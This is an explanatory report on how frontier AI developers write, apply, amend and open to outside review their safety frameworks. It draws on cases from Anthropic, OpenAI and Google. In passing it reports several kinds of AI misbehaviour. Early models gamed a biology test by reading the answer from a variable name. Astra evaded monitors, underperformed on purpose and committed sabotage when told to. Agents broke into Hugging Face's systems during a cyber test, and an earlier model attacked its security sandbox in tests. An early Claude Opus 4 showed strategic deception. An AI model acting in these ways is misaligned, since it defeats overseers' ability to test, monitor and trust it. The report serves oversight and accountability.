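# External audit and public disclosure of frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

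## What safety frameworks, evaluations and audits are

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. US laws mostly count a model as frontier if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead includes any general-purpose model whose abilities are no more than a year behind the best.

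A safety framework is a policy that a frontier AI developer writes for itself and publishes. It names the severe risks the company tests its models for, which usually include biological weapons and large cyberattacks. It also sets the level of ability at which the company will act and the measures it will then take, which can go as far as withholding the model. The company runs the tests itself and decides whether it has followed the framework. Customers, governments and rivals mostly learn only what the company chooses to tell them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) points out that the board and much of the staff may also know little about what happens.

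People who find this unsatisfactory have proposed two remedies. One is disclosure, in which the company publishes more about its tests, safeguards and incidents. The other is an independent audit, in which an outside party examines non-public evidence and compares the company's claims and conduct with a stated standard.

### From a voluntary promise to a legal duty

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. The company committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its protections were inadequate for its models' abilities. The policy kept checking inside the company, with a designated employee reporting every quarter to the board and to a second governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.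 It mentioned external audits only in a rough sketch of a later safety level that Anthropic had not yet defined.

The idea came from ARC Evals, a research group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which followed a week later, describes such a policy as a statement of what level of ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. The conditional form was appealing because the company would stop only if tests showed a danger, so people who feared a catastrophe and people who thought the fear premature could accept the same document. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a company was carrying out its policy. The group expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and hoped they would serve as a testbed for third-party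 audits and regulation. It revised that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that people would see company policies as a good substitute for law.

Governments took up the idea the following spring. Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. According to the press release, a company that could not keep the risk below its thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or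 system at all".

The wording on outside scrutiny was much weaker. The companies promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep the promise by stating that it doesn't.

Some companies missed the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published as of December 2025. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by then. The list includes ten of the original sixteen, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

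By then some lawmakers had made the promise a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI take on similar obligations. When a law requires a company to comply with its own framework, it matters a good deal whether outsiders can tell if it does.

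### Five ways of checking one claim

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, releases a model and states that the model gives no serious help with biological weapons. Larkfield uses "serious help" roughly as real developers do, to mean significantly helping someone with a basic technical education to make and use such a weapon. Larkfield has also promised in its framework to test every model with qualified biologists before release and to give the results to a release committee.

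The claim could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but Larkfield's safeguards (training the model to refuse, filters that catch misuse) keep users from reaching it. Anthropic distinguished between the two in its first policy, reasoning that someone who stole a model could almost certainly remove its refusal training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

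Five kinds of check bear on Larkfield's claim, and people often confuse them.

| Check | Who does it | What they see | Standard | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The company's staff, sometimes with hired experts | The model at any stage, with safeguards on or off | The company's own thresholds | Managers and the board; the public gets the company's summary |
| External evaluation | Research groups, specialist firms, government institutes | Usually the model as customers see it; a few evaluators get more | The evaluator's tests, or tests agreed with the company | The company; sometimes the public |
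| Internal audit | Auditors who answer to the board, on staff or under contract | In principle, any internal record | Company policy and professional standards for controlling risk | The board and senior management |
| Compliance audit | An independent outside firm | Documents and interviews; in deeper audits, logs and systems | The company's framework, or the law | The company, and whoever it or the law lets in |
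| Audit of adequacy | Independent outside experts | Non-public evidence on models, security and decisions | Law, industry practice, and whether the measures suffice for the risk | The board and perhaps a regulator in full; the public in summary |

**Internal testing.** Larkfield's staff can question the model about pathogens, spend weeks trying to get around its safeguards, and run a trial in which novices try to plan laboratory work with and without it. In 2023, Anthropic expected testing to include trials of this kind and dozens of hours of adversarial testing by leading experts on each topic. No outsider has comparable access. Staff can also test a version without refusal training. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so a tester who mistakes refusal for inability will underestimate the danger.

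Good internal tests are therefore the most direct evidence for both readings of the claim, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether Larkfield looked hard enough or reported what it found. The people doing the tests work for a company that wants to launch, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) compares the policy to pre-market testing in the car and aviation industries. The comparison is incomplete because aircraft designs need a regulator's approval, and one of the lessons Brundage and colleagues take from the Boeing 737 MAX disasters is that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest.

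**External evaluation.** Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. In practice, outside evaluators look mostly at models. If Larkfield gives a group of independent biologists three weeks with its model and they get nothing useful out of it, that is real evidence from people with no stake in the launch, though its strength depends on their skill and access. They might also find a flaw early enough for Larkfield to fix it. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found problems before release that developers then fixed.

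The biologists know only about the version they tested. Their finding may no longer hold if Larkfield later relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool, and it never covered the unreleased model that Larkfield's researchers use without any filters. The biologists also don't learn whether the release committee read their report. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, and that companies sometimes do not name the evaluators they use.

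An **internal auditor** checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board, but does not test the model's knowledge of pathogens. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what an internal audit could cover into three areas: the model; the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, and protection of the numerical weights that make up the trained model); and governance, meaning who decides on a release and who can overrule them. At Larkfield, an internal auditor could discover that engineers had switched off the misuse filter for one large customer, or that the biologists' report reached the committee a day after it approved the release.

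No amount of questioning the model would reveal those facts. But the result goes to the board, the public may never hear of it, and an in-house auditor is an employee of the developer. Few developers say much about whether they have internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives its highest score for internal audit, 50%, to Microsoft, for placing its framework under corporate procedures that include "independent internal audit". It is unclear whether those auditors look at AI risks or only at procedure. Google DeepMind and xAI score 10%.

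In a **compliance audit**, an outsider checks whether the company did what its framework or the law requires. Homewood and colleagues prefer the word "review" when the company set the rules itself, and keep "audit" for legal duties and more formal procedures, but both check whether the company followed the rules.

The auditor first has to turn the developer's promises into things that can be checked. Larkfield promised to "test every model with qualified biologists before release". Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking such a commitment into controls with yes-or-no answers. For Larkfield, an auditor could ask whether at least two biologists from outside the product team took part, whether they tested the version that went on sale, and whether their report is dated before the release decision. An auditor who sees only organisation charts and board minutes will have trouble answering these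 questions. Interviewing staff and reading the logs makes them much easier to answer, but it costs more and increases the risk of leaks.

A clean result would show that Larkfield kept its promises, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust, but it would be little evidence about the weapons. Larkfield would pass by running a weak test if that was all it had promised, and if it wrote only that it "may" consult biologists, it would pass whether or not it consulted them. Anthropic limited its own third-party reviews in this way, to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A company can also fail an audit when its model is harmless, for example by missing a deadline. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance covered companies' compliance with their frameworks.

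**Audit of adequacy.** Suppose Larkfield kept its promise by having two biologists spend an afternoon on multiple-choice questions. A compliance auditor would find that Larkfield did what it promised. An auditor of adequacy would ask whether that afternoon could have revealed a danger if there was one. The auditor would also ask whether Larkfield's threshold is sensible, whether the filters can withstand a determined attacker, and whether a thief could steal the weights and run the model without the filters.

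This check comes closest to the claim itself, and its standard is the least settled. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors use the company's policies, the applicable rules and industry best practice as the standard. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in other industries. An auditor therefore has no agreed figure to hold Larkfield to and must rely on judgment. A favourable verdict would mean only that the evidence supports the claim, to a stated degree of confidence, for the system as it stood when audited. It could not prove that no user will ever extract something dangerous, and a short audit could miss deliberate deception by the company.

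Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean both checking a developer's claims and judging its practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information. They wrote that, as of December 2025, this "does not yet exist". There are narrower exercises, such as METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

### Disclosure and verification

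Disclosure and verification can each happen without the other. Disclosure is what a company tells outsiders. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.

Larkfield might publish a 150-page system card (the document that developers issue with a model to report its tests and safeguards) with sample questions, scores and a description of the novice trial. A biologist could read it and object that the questions were too easy, which would not be possible with a one-line assurance. That scrutiny is useful, but the biologist would still have to trust that Larkfield had reported the scores accurately and had not withheld worse results.

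Or Larkfield might give an auditor free access to its records for six months and then publish a single sentence saying that the audit took place. Technology companies already do something similar with security certificates, which they advertise while showing the reports only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues cite a nuclear example, the reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators. A plant may say that a review happened, but the results stay confidential. The board may learn a great deal from such a review, but the public learns only that it took place.

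Some of this secrecy is legitimate. A detailed account of how a model might help build a weapon could help someone build one, and a full description of a company's defences would help a thief. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because much of the relevant evidence has to stay confidential and takes an expert to interpret. They propose that an auditor see the evidence and write a report. The board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version, and everybody else would get a shortened one. Transparency indices score companies on what they publish, so a company can score highly on claims that nobody has verified.

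As of December 2026, no US law in force requires an independent audit of a developer's safety framework, but Illinois has enacted a law that will require such audits starting in 2028.

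## How a safety framework works, from risk threshold to release

The company that writes a safety framework also makes nearly all the decisions under it, including which risks it covers, whether to release a model, and how to revise the rules later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. For Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, the table describes the texts published in 2025.

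| Framework | Risks covered | Form of threshold | Who makes the final decision | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Descriptions in words; for research, also a doubling of the pace of AI progress | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case leans on rivals' risks | The CEO and the officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust |
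| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Two levels described in words, High and Critical | The CEO or a delegate, advised by a safety group; the board can reverse the decision | The safety group recommends; the CEO or a delegate decides |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI | "Critical capability levels" described in words | Google's internal governance bodies | Google |
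| Meta, version 1.1, February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | How far a model helps someone carry out a specified catastrophe | Senior managers | Meta |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Partly numerical scores on chosen tests | xAI, with staff responsible for particular risks | xAI |

### Choosing the risks

OpenAI starts from a list of conceivable harms and applies five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe, where "severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, approves the resulting scenarios.

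Three kinds of ability met OpenAI's criteria in 2025. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It dropped persuasion from the framework, reasoning that the problem needs society-wide remedies and that its usage rules already cover political manipulation. thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a need for action by society does not excuse the company from acting too. The first version had included a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. After the revision, the framework no longer required OpenAI to test for this ability or hold back a model that had it.

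Anthropic's framework has thresholds for two grades of chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and for the automation of research. It has none for cyberattacks, the risk that led OpenAI to delay its most capable model in August 2026. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and says the framework should stay focused on the catastrophes it considers most important.

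### Setting the thresholds

A capability threshold restates a feared outcome as a description of what a model can do. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, which is close to the fictional Larkfield's "serious help". The higher threshold covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Biologists can understand both descriptions, but two of them could look at the same test results and disagree on whether the help was significant.

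Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic both worry about AI that speeds up AI research, but they measure it differently. OpenAI sets its Critical level at a superhuman research agent, or a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold at a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly comes from automation. Because progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles the improvement in a year. If computing power and better methods together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

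Anthropic must then estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold is not met if progress holds steady, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI tools. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

xAI's 2025 text contains firmer figures. One target is that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted queries. An outsider could check that number, but it measures only how often the model refuses.

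### Testing

OpenAI first runs automated tests on each model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed one of the framework's actual thresholds. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower, more expensive work such as laboratory studies.

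OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how provisional the scores are. In one biology test, models predict whether variants of a virus shell will assemble properly. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at a correlation of 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528. For three newer tests built on unpublished laboratory data, OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold "is difficult" and chose figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test in which a model had to find the one protein in a set of five that binds its target. The testers had not told the models how many binders there were, but some early versions of the model worked it out from a variable name in the test's software that contained "single_true".

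Anthropic's first policy was more binding. It specified tests in advance, the share of computing power to use for drawing out a model's abilities, and a safety margin in case those abilities grew further. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one, and that a fixed test could miss new dangers or raise false alarms.

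That is a reasonable account of the science, but it means the company designs the tests, scores them and decides what counts as a pass. The judgment gets harder as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage rather than rely on those assessments alone.

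Outsiders may not be able to tell who does the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Safeguards and the decision to release

If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI considers how to prevent harm from malicious users and from the model acting on its own. The company can argue that malicious users won't succeed because the model reliably refuses harmful requests, monitoring will catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. It can also argue that the model won't cause harm on its own because, for instance, it cannot reach anything it could damage. Staff collect these arguments in a Safeguards Report, with evidence on how well each measure works and an estimate of the remaining risk.

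OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the safeguards sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document doesn't commit OpenAI to much. The objection seems right, because two honest committees could read the same Safeguards Report and reach opposite conclusions while both following the rules.

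OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the CEO or someone the CEO designates decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership can overrule the group or decide without its recommendation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, both bodies must approve the assessment. Anthropic publishes this overall assessment in Risk Reports every three to six months rather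 than with each release. It also publishes a separate risk analysis for any new model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed.

### One threshold, from wording to release

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a rare case in which the public can follow one threshold from start to finish, although almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025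 text contains no such standard, and its security requirements cover only the High level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

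OpenAI slowed development but did not halt it. Astra work that met the new controls continued, as did smaller-scale training. OpenAI could answer that it had specified the controls and was applying them, but it was writing the standard while deciding what the standard allowed. On 18 August, it was still promising to revise the framework (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

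Even so, OpenAI did show restraint. It had already paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and it estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

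The evidence that Astra had reached the threshold was strong, but not uniform. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into exploits, but OpenAI discounted this result because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then tested Astra on targets it could not have memorised. Its experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it had an attack that worked on a build without some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

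Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited the words "many" and "hardened" in the definition of the Critical threshold to keep the model at High. It instead declared the model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

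In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of cases. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

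However, OpenAI also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. Monitoring was therefore a weaker safeguard against Astra than against its predecessor. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient, and the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

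The framework gave OpenAI a reason to warn the public about an unreleased model and to spend money and time on protections. But no figure in the framework determined whether 27 days or a refusal rate of 91.5% was enough, so the company decided both itself.

### Publishing the results

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for release, with redactions where needed. The promise covers "major deployments", and OpenAI decides which those are. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, discloses that it has redacted them and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. Both companies cover their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI published one for the California and EU rules in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

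A system card is most useful on the day a model is released, when people are deciding whether to rely on it and any danger from it begins. In 2025, developers released several models with a late system card or none.

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. A short card appeared on 16 April, about three weeks later, and outside experts complained that it contained little about safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at Seoul.
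- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released this model on 14 April 2025 and issued no system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model. The company published the second version of its framework, with the promise about major deployments, the next day.
- **Grok 4.** xAI launched the model on 9 July 2025 with no system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The card that xAI later published carries the date 20 August, six weeks after launch.

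Google and OpenAI may have run the tests in these cases. Each company based its explanation on a category it had defined itself. Google called its model "experimental", and OpenAI called its model "not frontier". Google's explanation is weaker, because members of the public could use the model during those three weeks and a model can have a dangerous ability while it is still experimental.

OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release and then corrected it several times in September. One revision added that the absence of observed failures in the alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", a caution that buyers who read only the first version missed.

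### Amending the framework

Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its safety framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and list what has changed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and the leadership decides whether to adopt them. Neither company has to get consent from anyone outside its governing bodies or give notice before a change takes effect.

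Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and readers can see in its change log what happened when a rule became inconvenient. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed its lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and in one domain the tests had not been designed to establish the required safety margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the deadline had led to rushed work, and dropped the fixed margin because the science could not support a precise figure.

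The reasons are plausible, and few companies publish such a list. But the company that missed the requirements also judged how much the misses mattered, and it later relaxed the requirements.

The timing of a change can raise the same doubt. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant for models that could help with weapons, so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get help by tricking the model than through a theft. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the rule because the analysis had improved or because the deadline was close.

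### How the promise to pause weakened

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its protections fell short. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the version 2 series, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. This already left some leeway, since Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the safeguards in place at once. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to work out the tests for each safety level before building models of the level below.

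Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral pledge. Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that a developer whose model crosses the research threshold make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

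Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on all developers. If one stopped to build protections while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

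What remains of the pledge depends on competitors, and applies to models that cross the research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

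Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic expects such a race, and has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause in that case. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to stop whenever it sees fit, which it could already do without a policy.

Chris Painter of METR told *Time* when version 3.0 came out that he worried about danger rising gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold may be crude, but employees, journalists and regulators can all see when a company has crossed it. They have much less to point to when the company instead judges the overall balance of risk and benefit. Every developer can also make the collective action argument. If each makes its restraint conditional on the others', and each can find a rival that looks careless, none of them will stop.

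Anthropic's argument also has some merit. A promise that the company expected to break under pressure would have misled people who relied on it, and the new version adds duties, including regular Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. Those duties give outsiders more information about the risk but do less to limit it, since Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

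OpenAI's clause on rivals is narrower. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Outsiders could at least see whether OpenAI had made the announcement. But if the other developer's safeguards were very weak, OpenAI could lower its own standards a long way and still be more protective.

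### Why let developers write the rules?

The best argument for self-written frameworks is that the companies have the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's staff could watch Astra work on a browser for 41 hours and see from the model's reasoning that a test was leaking its own answer. A company can also change a bad rule in weeks. A regulator who had fixed the cyber tests a year earlier would have been holding Astra to tests that no longer told strong models apart. OpenAI retired both cyber tests it had used for the High level because models were scoring close to the maximum. Anthropic had the same experience with its fixed tests, margins and schedules.

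A framework can also help the people inside a company who want to be careful, because a public commitment makes it easier to get staff and money for work that competes with the next product. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among its policy's past successes.

This is a good reason for developers to design the tests and propose the safeguards, but a much weaker reason for them to make the final decision on whether the results are good enough. That decision also depends on how much risk other people should bear, and developers have no special expertise in that question and a large financial interest in the answer. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in its policy, which says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI has moved some way in the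 same direction. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that OpenAI was working on a framework for this.

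## The outside reviews that developers promise and receive

### What the frameworks promise

In December 2025, six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, along with the passages each score was based on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

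Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up part of the shortfall without new science. The gap between the combined best practices and the median is widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still immature.

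On the criterion for external audit, G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% and Cohere 25%. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company could score well without ever having hired an auditor. Despite their low scores, Google and Meta both let an outside group test their internal models a few months later.

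Anthropic earned its 75% by promising, in the second series of its policy, to commission a third-party review about once a year. The review would cover only procedure. Anthropic noted that nobody had reviewed such a policy before and said it expected to adjust the review's scope.

There is a practical case for that limit. The company's records can show whether staff finished a test before the deadline or sent the results to the board, but not whether the test was hard enough to rule out a dangerous ability, because the industry has no agreed standard for that. A reviewer who judged the test's adequacy would also be second-guessing the release decision, which the policy leaves to Anthropic's executives.

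Anthropic has since changed its promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February 2026, it says it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its Risk Reports. A Risk Report argues that the danger from the company's models is acceptable, so a review of one does concern substance. But "work towards" is weaker than promising a yearly review, and someone rescoring the policy today could defend a figure above or below 75%. OpenAI's 50% needs no such adjustment because the company was still using its April 2025 text when it released Astra.

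Some companies have also made a promise outside their frameworks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because of the "or", a company can keep this pledge by letting outsiders test its models, without letting anyone examine its conduct.

### Three jobs for an outside reviewer

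The large developers have their own account of what outsiders are for. Their industry association set it out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test, examine whether it measures the right thing, or follow the developer's reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe.
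- **Robustness** means testing the model or its safeguards with methods the assessor has chosen, to see whether the developer's conclusion survives a different approach.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks, for example in a field where the relevant information is secret.

Confirmation comes closest to auditing, but it is demanding because the assessor needs an almost identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules to repeat a test properly. Even then, the results will vary somewhat because the models' answers are partly random. The Forum suggests focusing confirmation on results that are surprising or close to a threshold.

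The Forum excludes auditing and regulatory compliance from its report. It leaves developers to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and says that few organisations can do the work well.

### Testing before release

Most outside testing before release is robustness or supplementation work. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government funds, does both. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published their own technical reports.

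Apollo Research, a British group that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, wrote that it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. The episode reflects well on Apollo's independence and Anthropic's candour. But Apollo's warning applied to a version that customers never used, and the public had to rely on Anthropic's own statement about the fix.

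METR has published more about its terms than most evaluators. It is funded by donations, and the companies it evaluates give it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It therefore doesn't need fees from developers, although it can't do much without their cooperation.

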